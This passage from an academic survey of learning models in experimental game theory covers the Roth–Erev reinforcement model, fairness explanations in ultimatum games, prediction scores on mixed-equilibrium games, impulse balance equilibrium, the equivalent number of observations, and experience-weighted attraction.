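The three versions of the model behave differently in the long run. The cutoff version can settle permanently on a demand below 9, and even on an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. With experimentation, no strategy can ever come to be played all the time. With forgetting as well, demands in the ultimatum game eventually rise towards 9.

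This takes a very long time. After 100,000 rounds from random starting values, 9 was the most common demand in 5 of 100 runs with a cutoff and in about as many with experimentation alone. With forgetting added, 9 was the most common in only 12 runs, but 8 was in another 80. Roth and Erev continued five runs of each version to a million rounds, and the version with forgetting reached 9 in all five while the others did not. The versions behaved much alike up to about 10,000 rounds.

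Roth and Erev concluded that a learning model's most useful predictions are for what they called the intermediate term. This period begins when the learning curve flattens, which took some tens of rounds in these simulations. In the ultimatum game, it lasted for thousands of rounds or more. They compared the intermediate term to the shape of a coastline. Even if the sea eventually turns every coast into a sandy beach, the difference between granite and sandstone explains why some coasts have cliffs now.

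Roth and Erev gave two main reasons for caring less about the long-run limit of learning. First, economic environments rarely stay the same for long enough to reach it. Roth had studied several labour markets that hire once a year, and none had gone more than fifty years without a change large enough to make it a different game. Second, when learning becomes slow, small influences that the model leaves out can outweigh it, just as an occasional volcanic eruption matters more to a coastline than erosion that takes millennia.

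The argument is convincing as a warning against using limit theorems to predict experiments, but the agreement between the versions over ten rounds is weaker support than it may seem. With a forgetting parameter of 0.001, a player loses only 1% of her accumulated propensities in ten rounds, so the version with forgetting could hardly have differed from the others by then. The agreement up to 10,000 rounds is stronger evidence, but no experiment has comparable data. Because the versions agree over ten rounds, data from ten rounds cannot show which one is right.

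Roth and Erev conjectured that the perfect equilibrium and the learning model's intermediate-term prediction will usually both describe behaviour well when they coincide, as they do in the market and best-shot games. In the ultimatum game the two differ, and the learning model described behaviour better.

### How much the starting values explain

The simulations used the first two rounds of each experiment to predict the last two. The model therefore took as given that Israeli proposers started out more demanding than Slovenian ones, and did not explain why. For the ultimatum game in the United States and Slovenia, a forecast of no change predicts the most common demand in round 10 as well as the model does. The simulations add more in Israel, where the most common demand moved from 5 to 6, and in the market game. In the market game, only one of the first 64 American offers fell in the top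 category, yet the simulated buyers came to favour that category.

Roth and Erev considered this dependence informative. Although the model ignores what players know, it could follow the best-shot game under both information conditions when given different starting values for each. They took this to suggest that knowing the other player's payoffs mainly affects how people begin, and that people then adapt in a similar way. Similarly, they suggested that players in different countries might begin differently because they perceive the game differently, even if they learn in the same way. They called the idea somewhat speculative, and the model's large error under partial information makes it less secure for the best-shot game.

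Some of the starting values rest on very few observations. In the United States, responders faced only six demands of 7 or more in the first two rounds. They rejected three and accepted the only demand of 9. After pooling, half of the simulated American responders' initial propensity went to the strategy of accepting every demand. In Slovenia, responders saw one demand of 8, which they rejected, and none of 9, so the strategies that accept such demands started with a propensity of zero. In the cutoff version, a propensity of zero stays at zero, so the Slovenian runs could not have reached the perfect equilibrium, however long they lasted.

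### Learning or fairness

The Erev–Roth model takes the first rejections in the data as given and explains only why rejections continue. Another explanation is that people reject unequal offers because they dislike them, in which case they may have nothing to learn.

Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, explained the main features of the same four-country data in this way. In their model, a player's satisfaction depends on both players' earnings and on an element of uncertainty. They found that responders on average placed a negative value on proposers' earnings in every country. If a responder subtracts 0.2 for each unit the proposer gets, a demand of 9 is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 to her, so she rejects it, while a demand of 5 is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Since both approaches can describe these data, a good fit does not favour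 learning over preferences.

Prasnikar and Roth chose games for which competing explanations of bargaining behaviour made clearly different predictions. The best-shot game offers some evidence against the simplest explanation based on fairness, that people refuse very unequal divisions. Under that explanation, player 2 should have refused to provide four units for $0.42 while player 1 earned $3.70, yet this division became the most common outcome. Fairness could still matter in the ultimatum game, where an even split is available and a low offer may seem like a deliberate insult.

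Andreoni and Blanchard (2006), in *Testing subgame perfection apart from fairness in ultimatum games*, tried to measure the influences of subgame perfection and fairness separately. They recruited 120 people for two sessions, divided each session into three groups, and had everyone make one decision a day for ten days. Proposers offered part of 100 tokens, and responders stated the smallest offer they would accept. One group played the standard game with a new partner each day. In the "round robin" group, each person played her decision against all ten people in the other role and earned the average result. The tournament group played the same way, but each person's pay depended on how her average ranked among the ten people in her own role, from $5 for the highest to nothing for the lowest.

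Under the tournament rule, a responder competes only with other responders, and her rejection cannot reduce the total paid to proposers. This removes the usual reason for rejecting an unfair division. The smallest acceptable offer stayed around 20% of the tokens in the standard and round-robin games, but fell to about 10% in the tournament by the last day. Even so, at most 40% of tournament responders in any round would accept an offer of one token. Andreoni and Blanchard concluded that by round 10 fairness accounted for about half of responders' departure from the perfect equilibrium, and imperfect learning for the rest.

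That division is only approximate. Andreoni and Blanchard acknowledge that the tournament may have confused people, which would make fairness look less important than it is. The payment rule could bias the result the other way. Rejecting an offer of 10 tokens cost a responder 5 cents in the round-robin game, but in the tournament it could cost her a place in the ranking, worth at least 50 cents. A responder who learned only from rewards could therefore learn to accept low offers faster in the tournament, even if she had never cared about fairness.

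The proposers' behaviour supports the idea that noisy feedback slows learning. In the first session, the average tournament offer fell to 19.8% by the last day. In the second, it was still 49.8% on the last day, although responders were by then willing to accept about 10% on average. Responders' limits had varied much more in the second session (a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points, against 9.8 in the first), so the most profitable offer changed a lot from day to day. Ten rounds were too few to complete the learning, so Andreoni and Blanchard called for experiments with dozens or hundreds of rounds.

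Roth also took part in a more direct test of the mechanism. Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, varied how much experience proposers and responders had. If proposers abandon low offers before responders learn to accept them, changing the relative amounts of experience should change how play develops. The design let the researchers observe responders learning as the models predict, which earlier experiments had not shown.

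Ordinary repeated play gives different results. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played the standard ultimatum game repeatedly with changing partners. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and to reject low ones. They were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger. Cooper and Dutcher found that reciprocity, in which people reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, fitted these patterns better than adaptive learning or a fixed dislike of unequal payoffs did.

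The rise in rejections is a serious problem for the basic model when money is the only reward. A responder who accepts more demands never earns less than a stricter one facing the same demands. Her probability of accepting any demand therefore cannot fall on average, whatever her starting propensities. The learning rule could produce more rejections only if its reinforcements included something besides money, such as satisfaction from punishing a greedy proposer. If rejecting a demand of 9 were worth 2 units to a responder and accepting it were worth 1, she would learn to reject it.

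## Predicting play in games with mixed equilibria

In 1998, Erev and Roth moved from ten-round experiments to games with at least 100 rounds and a single, mixed equilibrium. Most were constant-sum games, in which two players compete for a fixed total. Erev and Roth used eleven published games and ran one new experiment. They left out experiments in which players could have gained by returning favours.

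Five of the twelve games follow Suppes and Atkinson's design, in which each player has two choices and the pair of choices determines each player's chance of a "correct" outcome. Suppes and Atkinson ran four of them with 20 pairs each, for about 200 rounds and without monetary payoffs. In the new experiment, Erev and Roth had ten pairs play one of these games for 500 rounds, paid 0.1 shekel for each correct outcome, and did not show players the payoff table. The other seven games came from four groups of experimenters, gave each player two to five strategies, and lasted 105 to 640 rounds.

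### Scoring a prediction

Erev and Roth divided each experiment into blocks of rounds and compared the observed proportion of each choice in a block with the predicted one. The mean squared deviation (MSD) for a game is the average of the squared differences. Suppose players chose A in 40% of rounds in one block and 50% in the next, and a model predicts 45% and 60%. The squared differences are 0.0025 and 0.0100, so the MSD is 0.00625, which is usually multiplied by 100 and reported as 0.625. The overall score is the unweighted average of the MSDs for the twelve games.

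A learning model has to be simulated to produce a prediction, whereas an equilibrium prediction can be calculated directly. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2002) describe a fitting procedure similar to Erev and Roth's. For every combination of parameter values on a grid, they simulated 500 pairs playing 200 rounds. They kept the combination whose choice frequencies, in blocks of 20 rounds, came closest to those of real players.

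A modeller can fit the parameters to each game separately, to all twelve games together, or to eleven games to predict the twelfth, which is the most demanding test. The one-parameter model scored 1.02 on that test and 1.00 with one value of the initial strength S(1) fitted to all twelve games. The two scores are close because leaving out one game hardly changes the best value of a single parameter. With a separate S(1) for each game, the score fell to 0.68, so the best speed of learning differs between games. The three-parameter model scored 0.59 with one set of values for all the games and 0.35 with a separate set for each. The 0.35 score required 36 fitted values, whereas equilibrium predictions require none.

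The table gives the MSD (×100) for each game. Each model uses one set of parameters for all twelve games. The fictitious play model has four parameters and chooses partly at random. The learning models' scores come from Erev and Roth. Sarin and Vahid recalculated the equilibrium scores, which differ slightly from the originals.

| Game | Equilibrium | One-parameter model | Three-parameter model | Fictitious play |
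|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppes–Atkinson, game 2 | 7.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Suppes–Atkinson, game 8 | 6.91 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Suppes–Atkinson, game 3, payoffs known | 7.60 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Suppes–Atkinson, game 3, payoffs unknown | 7.30 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Suppes–Atkinson, game 3, new experiment | 6.12 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Malcolm and Lieberman | 2.11 | 2.27 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
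| O'Neill | 0.14 | 1.81 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Rapoport and Boebel, win 10 or lose 6 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Rapoport and Boebel, win 15 or lose 1 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Ochs, top prize 9 | 2.24 | 2.71 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| Ochs, top prize 4 | 1.37 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| Ochs, top prize 1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Average of the five Suppes–Atkinson games | 7.02 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
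| Average of the other seven | 1.12 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Average of all twelve | 3.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Over all twelve games, the typical error is about 19 percentage points for equilibrium, 10 for the one-parameter model, and 8 for both the three-parameter model and fictitious play.

### Where the advantage comes from

Erev and Roth concluded that even the one-parameter model "robustly outperforms the equilibrium predictions". It does predict better on average across all twelve games, but it beats equilibrium in only six of them, including the five Suppes–Atkinson games. Equilibrium predicts better on average in the seven games outside that group. The conclusion fits the three-parameter model better, because that model beats equilibrium in ten games and predicts better on average in both groups.

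The Suppes–Atkinson games have a lot of weight in the overall average because they use one design repeatedly. If each of the five groups of games counted equally, the scores would be about 2.3 for equilibrium, 1.4 for the one-parameter model and 0.7 for the three-parameter model. The ranking would be the same, but with a smaller gap.

Game 3 shows why equilibrium predicts play so badly in this design. Row's chances of winning are as follows, and Column wins whenever Row does not.

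| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 30% | 80% |
| Row plays B | 40% | 10% |

In equilibrium, Row plays A with probability 3/8 and Column plays A with probability 7/8. If both start by choosing at random, A wins for Row 55% of the time and B only 25%, so Row learns to play A more often, moving away from 3/8. B becomes the better choice for her only once Column plays A more than 7/8 of the time. Column has only a weak incentive to play A more, since at the start A wins for him 65% of the time and B 55%. If Row learns from rewards, she can therefore play A more than 3/8 of the time for hundreds of rounds.

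This game also shows how much knowing the payoffs affected play. The one-parameter model made the same prediction for pairs who saw the payoff table and pairs who did not. That prediction was typically off by about 3 percentage points for the first group and 6 for the second, so the two groups' choice proportions can have differed by no more than about 9 points in a typical block.

In O'Neill's game, equilibrium is just as clearly the better predictor. Each player has four strategies. The row player wins if both play A, or if neither plays A and their choices differ. In equilibrium, both play A 40% of the time and each of the other strategies 20%. In a typical block, people's use of A was within about 4 percentage points of the equilibrium rate, while the one-parameter model's prediction missed it by about 13. A forecast of random choice, with A at 25%, would have missed by about 15, so learning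 did little to improve the model's prediction.

Part of the reason is again the direction of early incentives. Against an opponent who chooses at random, Row wins 25% of the time with A and 50% with any other strategy, so she should start by playing A less. A becomes her best choice only once Column plays it more than 40% of the time. Column's early incentives do lead toward equilibrium, because A wins for him 75% of the time against random play. The one-parameter model has 105 rounds to move away from random play, whereas people seem either to have done so at once or not to have started there.

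A round-by-round test is consistent with this account. For each of the 105 rounds, Sarin and Vahid compared the choices of the 25 players in each role with the model's predicted distribution. At the 5% level, they rejected the one-parameter model in 30 rounds for Row and 10 for Column, and equilibrium in 9 and 1. A correct theory would be rejected in about five rounds by chance. In the new 500-round experiment, they rejected equilibrium more often than the model, in 153 rounds for Row and 219 for Column, compared with 52 and 46 for the one-parameter model.

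The three games by Jack Ochs separate the theories less well. Row earns a prize of 9, 4 or 1, depending on the game, if both play A, and 1 if both play B. Column earns 1 if their choices differ. In equilibrium, Row plays A half the time in every game, and Column plays A with probability 1/10, 1/5 or 1/2, respectively. When the prize is 1, both players therefore choose A half the time, which is also where the learning models start, so all the scores for that game are close together. Ochs also had players announce how many times they would play A in the next ten rounds. They made only 56 or 64 of these decisions each, so a model of learning after every round suits the design poorly.

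Sarin and Vahid point out that the choice of blocks can also affect such scores. Suppose one model's predictions are 10 points too high in the first half of an experiment and 10 too low in the second, while another's are 5 points too high throughout. With two blocks, the second model has the lower MSD. With a single block, the first model's errors cancel, so its MSD is zero.

### Forty games drawn at random

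A more basic problem is that experimenters had chosen the games. Equilibrium predicted much worse in some researchers' games than in others', which Erev and colleagues later called an experimenter effect. The average over the published games therefore could not show how well a theory does in general. Their 2007 study used random games instead, each played for 500 rounds. They drew the four winning chances in each payoff table independently, with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, and kept the games with a unique mixed equilibrium. Such an equilibrium requires both chances on one diagonal of the table to exceed both on the other, which happens in about one draw in three.

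Because the games had only two possible payoffs, their equilibria did not depend on how players felt about risk. Erev and colleagues fitted the learning models to thirty games, each played by one pair. They tested the predictions on the other ten, each played by nine pairs, three from Boston, three from Haifa and three from Pittsburgh.

The next table shows how often players chose A in the ten test games. The first column gives Row's chance of winning when the choices are AA, AB, BA and BB, with Row's choice first. The equilibrium probabilities can be calculated from these chances by the method used for the first game in the opening section, which is the last game in the table.

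| Row's chances of winning (%) | Row: equilibrium | Row: first 100 rounds | Row: last 100 | Column: equilibrium | Column: first 100 rounds | Column: last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77, 35, 8, 48 | 49% | 59% | 61% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| 73, 74, 87, 20 | 99% | 80% | 86% | 79% | 37% | 28% |
| 63, 8, 1, 17 | 23% | 61% | 54% | 13% | 22% | 22% |
| 55, 75, 73, 60 | 39% | 32% | 28% | 45% | 62% | 43% |
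| 5, 64, 93, 40 | 47% | 35% | 40% | 21% | 36% | 27% |
| 46, 54, 61, 23 | 83% | 60% | 67% | 67% | 38% | 47% |
| 89, 53, 82, 92 | 22% | 35% | 26% | 85% | 45% | 57% |
| 88, 38, 40, 55 | 23% | 52% | 34% | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| 40, 76, 91, 23 | 65% | 54% | 55% | 51% | 42% | 43% |
| 69, 5, 13, 33 | 24% | 33% | 30% | 33% | 20% | 19% |

Equilibrium often predicts correctly whether players choose A more or less than half the time, but not by how much. In the first 100 rounds, its typical error against these averages was about 21 percentage points, while a forecast that everyone chooses A half the time would have missed by about 17. In the last 100 rounds, equilibrium did slightly better than that forecast, with an error of 18 points against 19.

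Equilibrium's largest failure is in predicting Column's behaviour in the second game. Equilibrium has Row play A in 67 of every 68 rounds, but the players in that role chose A in 86% of the last 100. Against that mixture, Column wins 25% of rounds with A and about 34% with B, so it makes sense for him to play mostly B, although equilibrium has him play mostly A. A modest departure from equilibrium by one player can therefore give the other a reason to depart from it too. Column's role in this game accounts for about 40% of equilibrium's squared error in the last 100 rounds, so ten random games are still a small sample.

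### Impulse balance equilibrium

Besides learning models, the alternatives to Nash equilibrium include impulse balance equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura proposed. It predicts fixed choice probabilities for experienced players. It assumes that a player who sees that her other action would have earned more feels an impulse towards that action, equal in strength to the difference in payoff. Her behaviour settles when the impulses in the two directions balance on average.

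The payoffs are adjusted first. A player's aspiration level is the largest payoff she can guarantee herself by always playing the same action, and the part of any payoff above that level is halved. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) explain in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* that payoffs below the aspiration level feel like losses, and that halving the gains makes losses weigh twice as much as gains.

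In the last game in the table, Row can guarantee herself a 13% chance of winning by playing B, so her chances of 69, 5, 13 and 33 become 41, 5, 13 and 23. Column's chances are 31, 95, 87 and 67. He can guarantee himself 67 by playing B, so his chances become 31, 81, 77 and 67.

Let *r* be the probability that Row plays A and *c* the probability that Column does. Row feels an impulse towards A of 41 − 13 = 28 when she has played B and Column A. She feels one towards B of 23 − 5 = 18 when she has played A and Column B. For Column, the impulse towards B is 81 − 31 = 50 when both have played A, and the impulse towards A is 77 − 67 = 10 when both have played B. The impulses balance when

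28·c(1 − r) = 18·r(1 − c) and 50·r·c = 10·(1 − r)(1 − c).

The solution is *r* = 0.36 and *c* = 0.26. Over all 500 rounds, the row players in the nine pairs played A about 32% of the time and the column players about 20%. Impulse balance was therefore off by about 4 and 6 percentage points, and Nash equilibrium, which predicts 24% and 33%, was off by about 8 and 13.

Erev and colleagues treated the weight on gains as a parameter instead of fixing it at one half. They got the best fit to the thirty games by dividing gains by 1.5 rather than 2.

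### The reinforcement rule of 2007

The reinforcement model in the 2007 study differs from the one that Erev and Roth tested in 1998. A strategy's propensity is a weighted average of its payoffs instead of a total. If a player chooses strategy *k* and receives *x*, then

q_k(t + 1) = (1 − w)·q_k(t) + w·x,

and the propensity of the other strategy stays the same. Choice follows the exponential rule with sensitivity λ. Both propensities start at the average payoff from random choice.

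The values λ = 8 and w = 0.25 fit the thirty games best. With a win worth 100 points and a loss worth nothing, Row's propensities in the last game in the table start at 30. A win with A raises A's propensity to 47.5, and a loss lowers it to 22.5. A strategy's four most recent payoffs carry 68% of the weight in its propensity. A player who follows this rule therefore reacts to failures, forgets quickly, and keeps learning at the same rate, none of which is true of the basic model.

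Good results for this rule therefore do not directly support accumulated payoffs or proportional choice. However, Erev and colleagues report similar results with many other learning models, including the 1998 reinforcement models. They found that the learning models differed much less from one another than from equilibrium.

### The equivalent number of observations

A mean squared error is hard to interpret by itself, so Erev and colleagues asked how many pairs a researcher would have to watch before the pairs' average predicted a new pair as well as the theory did. They call this number the theory's equivalent number of observations (ENO).

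The derivation starts from the variation among people. Let S² be the variance among players in the same role of the same game. Someone who knew the true average of all possible players would still make a mean squared error of S² when predicting a new player. Someone who knows only the average of *m* players makes an error of S² + S²/m, because that average is itself imprecise. If the theory's error is M, the two predictions are equally good when S²/m = M − S², so

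ENO = S² / (M − S²).

For the first 100 rounds of the ten test games, S² is 0.03204 and the reinforcement model's error is 0.0329. Its ENO is 0.03204/0.00086, or about 37. A researcher would therefore have to observe about 37 pairs playing a new game to predict another pair's early choices as well as this model does without any data from that game.

The table gives the ENO of each theory. In the normalised models, choices become less sensitive to propensities when payoffs vary more. Camerer and Ho's experience-weighted attraction model combines reward and belief learning.

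| Theory | Fitted parameters | First 100 rounds | Last 100 rounds | All 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | λ = 8, w = 0.25 | 37.4 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Normalised reinforcement | λ = 5, w = 0.6 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 14.0 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | λ = 12, w = 0.05 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 8.9 |
| Normalised fictitious play | λ = 2.5, w = 0.25 | 7.1 | 107.1 | 13.6 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | five parameters | 7.0 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
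| Impulse balance equilibrium | gains divided by 1.5 | 4.7 | 31.1 | 6.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | none | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

In the first 100 rounds, observing one pair of players predicts play better than the equilibrium does. In the last 100, the equilibrium predicts better than one observed pair, but not than two. Every other theory in the table predicts as well as several observed pairs in every period. Reinforcement learning is the most accurate early on and normalised fictitious play is the most accurate late, but they are equally accurate over the whole experiment. Reinforcement learning does this well without using the payoff table or the opponent's choices, both of which players could see.

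A forecast that everyone chooses A half the time would have an equivalent number of observations (ENO) of about 1.3 in the first 100 rounds. The learning models start from that same forecast, so nearly all of the reinforcement model's ENO of 37 in those rounds comes from predicting how play moves away from one half.

Experience-weighted attraction, which has five parameters, had the lowest error of any model on the thirty games used for fitting (0.0211, against 0.0223 for reinforcement). It did slightly worse than reinforcement in predicting play in the ten new games (0.0284 against 0.0274).

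Researchers can also use the ENO to combine a theory's prediction with data. When the theory's errors are unrelated to those of the sample, the best forecast gives the theory a weight of ENO/(ENO + *m*), where *m* is the number of pairs observed. After watching nine pairs for 100 rounds, a researcher should give a weight of about 80% to the reinforcement model, or about 8% to Nash equilibrium if using that theory instead.

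### How much weight the large numbers can bear

The very large ENO values deserve caution because the ENO divides by a tiny difference when a theory is nearly right on average. With nine players per role, M − S² equals the average squared gap between the prediction and the observed average, minus S²/9. For normalised fictitious play in the last 100 rounds, this is about 0.0046 − 0.0043. If the first number had been 0.0050, the ENO would have been about 52 instead of 107. That model's ranking above Nash equilibrium is reliable, since equilibrium's average squared gap is about 0.0325, but the ranking among the learning models is uncertain.

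A high ENO also does not mean that a theory can predict what an individual will do. The reinforcement model's typical error for a new player in the first 100 rounds was 18.1 percentage points. Knowing the true average for the role would have reduced this only to 17.9. The remaining error comes from differences between players, and larger differences raise the ENO even if the theory's own error stays the same.

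Chmura and colleagues tested predictions of both average and individual choices on a much larger data set, in which 864 people each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds. Each player had two strategies and faced opponents drawn at random from a small group. Half the games were constant-sum. The basic model reproduced the average frequencies relatively poorly, while two new rules, one based on impulse balance, came much closer. The basic model also predicted individual choices no better than a forecast based on the overall frequencies, without any learning.

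Chmura and colleagues used an extreme version of the basic model, with no initial strength. The simulated players chose at random until both strategies had earned something, and then chose each strategy with probability proportional to its total payoff. A player whose first payoffs were 10 from A and 1 from B would play A with probability 10/11 in the next round. Without an initial strength, nothing dampens the effect of early luck, and the model has no parameter to fit.

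Shachat and Swarthout tested the model by having people play against it. They first fitted the three-parameter model to the play of pairs of people in two games, each with two choices per player, and then had new participants play against a computer that followed it. People played the computer much as they played other people. The computer shifted systematically towards choices that exploited a participant's habits, but too weakly to earn a significant gain.

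People do better than that against a predictable opponent. In a 1972 experiment by John Fox that Shachat and Swarthout describe, participants played 200 rounds against a computer that chose its first action 60% of the time. Their best reply was always the same action, which they would choose only 21% of the time in equilibrium. They chose it about half the time at first and about 75% of the time towards the end.

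Shachat and Swarthout conclude that fitted learning models change too little from one round to the next, while people's beliefs and choices are volatile. Their criticism applies best to models with long memories. The 2007 reinforcement rule, which gives the latest payoff a quarter of the weight, is also volatile, and it predicted average play in the random games at least as well as models with longer memories.

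## Payoffs not received: belief learning, hybrid models and later rivals

The basic model does not use information that players in many experiments have. A player who knows her payoff table and sees what her opponent did can work out her forgone payoffs, which are what each strategy she did not play would have earned in that round. *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2000) uses a game that makes this easy. The two players divide 8 points in every round, and the table gives Row's share.

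| | Column plays Green | Column plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Green | 6 | 3 |
| Row plays Red | 3 | 5 |

Suppose Row plays Green and Column plays Red. Row earns 3 and can see that Red would have earned 5. In a model that subtracts the smallest payoff, Green's reinforcement is zero, so Row's propensities don't change. A player who forms beliefs would become more likely to play Red, because she now expects Column to play Red more often, and Red is her best reply to Red.

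### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho made the weight on forgone payoffs a parameter. Their model, experience-weighted attraction (EWA), gives each strategy a number called an attraction, which plays the part of a propensity. The exponential rule usually turns attractions into choice probabilities. Let π_k(t) be the payoff that strategy *k* earned in round *t*, or would have earned against what the opponents did. With φ again standing for forgetting, each round changes the attractions in two steps:

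1. The weight of past experience becomes N(t) = (1 − φ)(1 − κ)·N(t − 1) + 1.
2. Each attraction becomes A_k(t) = [(1 − φ)·N(t − 1)·A_k(t − 1) + d_k·π_k(t)] / N(t), where d_k is 1 for the strategy the player chose and δ for every other strategy.

The parameter κ determines whether payoffs accumulate. If κ = 0, attractions are averages of payoffs, but if κ = 1 and N starts at 1, N stays at 1 and every payoff adds to a running total, as in the Erev–Roth model.

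When δ = 0, forgone payoffs have no effect and EWA is a reinforcement rule. In the example above, suppose both attractions start at 1, with κ = 1, φ = 0 and λ = 1, and the smallest payoff is subtracted from every payoff. After the round in which Row played Green and Column played Red, Row's probability of choosing Red is still 0.50 if δ = 0, but rises to 0.73 if δ = 0.5 and to 0.88 if δ = 1.

With δ = 1 and κ = 0, EWA makes the same choices as a belief learner, although it contains no beliefs. In the opening section's example, Column had played A in four rounds out of ten, and fictitious play gave Row a 30.6% chance of winning with A. If Row averages the chance of winning that A would have given her in each of the ten rounds, she gets (4 × 69 + 6 × 5)/10, which is also 30.6%. An expected payoff is a weighted average of payoffs, so she can average her opponent's choices first or her own payoffs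 directly. When φ is above zero, older rounds count for less, which gives weighted fictitious play. When φ = 1, the player makes the best reply to the opponent's last choice.

EWA showed that reinforcement and belief learning both reinforce strategies with payoffs, and that they differ mainly in how much weight they give to payoffs the player did not receive. Economists and psychologists had often treated the two as fundamentally different.

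For values of δ between 0 and 1, the zero point matters again. Without the subtraction, δ = 0.5 would add 3 to Green's attraction and 2.5 to Red's, so the worse choice would gain more. Adding a constant to every payoff favours the strategy just played unless δ = 1.

### How much forgone payoffs count

Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to part of the data from constant-sum games, a coordination game and a number-guessing game, then used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so a forgone payoff counted about half as much as a received one. Forgetting was between 0 and about 0.2 per round, and κ ranged from 0 to 1. They generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games. An earlier version of the paper reported that reinforcement models often fitted the first part of the data better than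 belief models did but predicted the rest less well.

*Behavioural Game Theory*, a chapter by Camerer, Ho and Juin Kuan Chong, reports that researchers had estimated EWA on about 40 data sets. EWA often predicted better than either of its special cases, reinforcement and belief learning, but reinforcement did equally well in games with mixed equilibria. Estimates from 20 games were scattered over most of the possible parameter values, and those for many games with mixed equilibria were close to pure reinforcement. A δ of 0.5 therefore cannot be assumed for a game that nobody has played yet.

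Camerer, Ho and Chong responded with self-tuning EWA, which calculates the parameters from the player's own experience. The share of earlier experience that the player forgets is half of a surprise index, which compares the opponent's choice frequencies over the whole game with her latest choice. If the opponent chooses A for nine rounds and then B, her frequencies are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and her latest choice counts as 0 for A and 1 for B. The index is the sum of the squared differences, 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, so the player forgets 81% of earlier experience. If the opponent never changes her choice, the player forgets nothing.

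In games with only mixed equilibria, the index uses several recent rounds because some variation is expected. The weight δ is the share of experience the player retains, divided by the number of strategies used in equilibrium. In a game where that number is two, forgone payoffs therefore get a weight of at most one half. The value of κ rises as a player concentrates on fewer strategies. Only λ has to be estimated.

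Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted each model to 70% of the players in seven games and used it to predict the choices of the other 30%. Their reinforcement model was a later version in which choices depend on payoff variability. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the strategy to which each model gave the highest probability.

| Game | Random guess | Reinforcement | Weighted fictitious play | EWA | Self-tuning EWA |
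|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with a low and a high equilibrium | 7 | 45 | 25 | 47 | 47 |
| Coordination on the group's median choice | 14 | 74 | 82 | 79 | 74 |
| Guessing a fraction of the average guess | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Price matching | 1 | 41 | 36 | 43 | 46 |
| Games with mixed equilibria | 21 | 33 | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| Patent race | 18 | 65 | 53 | 65 | 65 |
| Entry into one of two markets | 50 | 70 | 66 | 70 | 70 |
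| All seven, same parameters except λ | – | 46 | 40 | 49 | 51 |

Reinforcement does well on hit rate, but that measure doesn't show its largest failure, which is in the guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins a prize. Most players win nothing in a given round, so a reinforcement learner hardly changes its choices. People did change theirs, and by round 5 half of them chose numbers from 1 to 10. The models' likelihood scores imply that reinforcement typically gave a player's actual choice a probability of about 1.3%, compared with 3.0% for EWA and 1% for a blind guess.

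Belief learning fails differently in the first game. Seven players each choose a number from 1 to 14, and their payoffs depend on their own number and the group's median. Everyone choosing 3 is an equilibrium that pays 60 cents, and everyone choosing 12 is one that pays $1.12. At either equilibrium, a choice one step away costs 2 cents and one two steps away costs 8. A belief learner with exponential choice considers only these differences, so her choices should be spread as widely around 3 as around 12. People's choices clustered more tightly around 12 than around 3.

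A δ below 1 produces this pattern. With δ = 0.5, choosing 12 at the high equilibrium earns a reinforcement of 112, while the neighbouring 11 gets half of 110, or 55, a gap of 57. At the low equilibrium the gap is 60 − 29 = 31. Players therefore stick more firmly to the choice that earned the larger payoff. Subtracting a minimum payoff widens both gaps by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change.

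Camerer, Ho and Chong also estimated each model on six of the games, used it to forecast opponents' choices in the seventh, and calculated how much more players would have earned by making the best reply to the forecast. In the guessing game, self-tuning EWA would have raised earnings by about 50%, EWA by 41% and belief learning by 27%, while reinforcement would have lowered them by 7%. In the games with mixed equilibria, reinforcement would have raised earnings by 5.8%, more than EWA's 3.0% but less than self-tuning EWA's 7.5%. Of all the learning models, reinforcement would have produced the highest earnings in the patent race, but it would have lowered earnings in three of the seven games.

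EWA's extra parameters help less when the game is new, as its results on the 2007 random games showed. The self-tuning version, which has one free parameter, avoids some of this problem. Ho, Camerer and Chong found in *The Economics of Learning Models* that it predicts behaviour in new games as well as the full model does.

### Choosing the strategy that looks best

In Sarin and Vahid's model, a player has the same information as a reinforcement learner but does not choose randomly. Her assessment of each strategy is a single number, the payoff she expects from it, and she always plays the strategy with the highest assessment. She updates her assessments the way the 2007 reinforcement rule updates propensities, giving the latest payoff a weight of *w*.

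Sarin and Vahid drew each player's initial assessments at random between the lowest and highest payoffs in the game. They then fitted one value of *w* to the twelve games that Erev and Roth had used. The mean squared deviation (×100) was 0.92 for their model and 1.00 for the one-parameter Erev–Roth model. When they predicted each game from the other eleven, the scores were 1.01 and 1.02, respectively. The three-parameter model's score was much lower, at 0.59.

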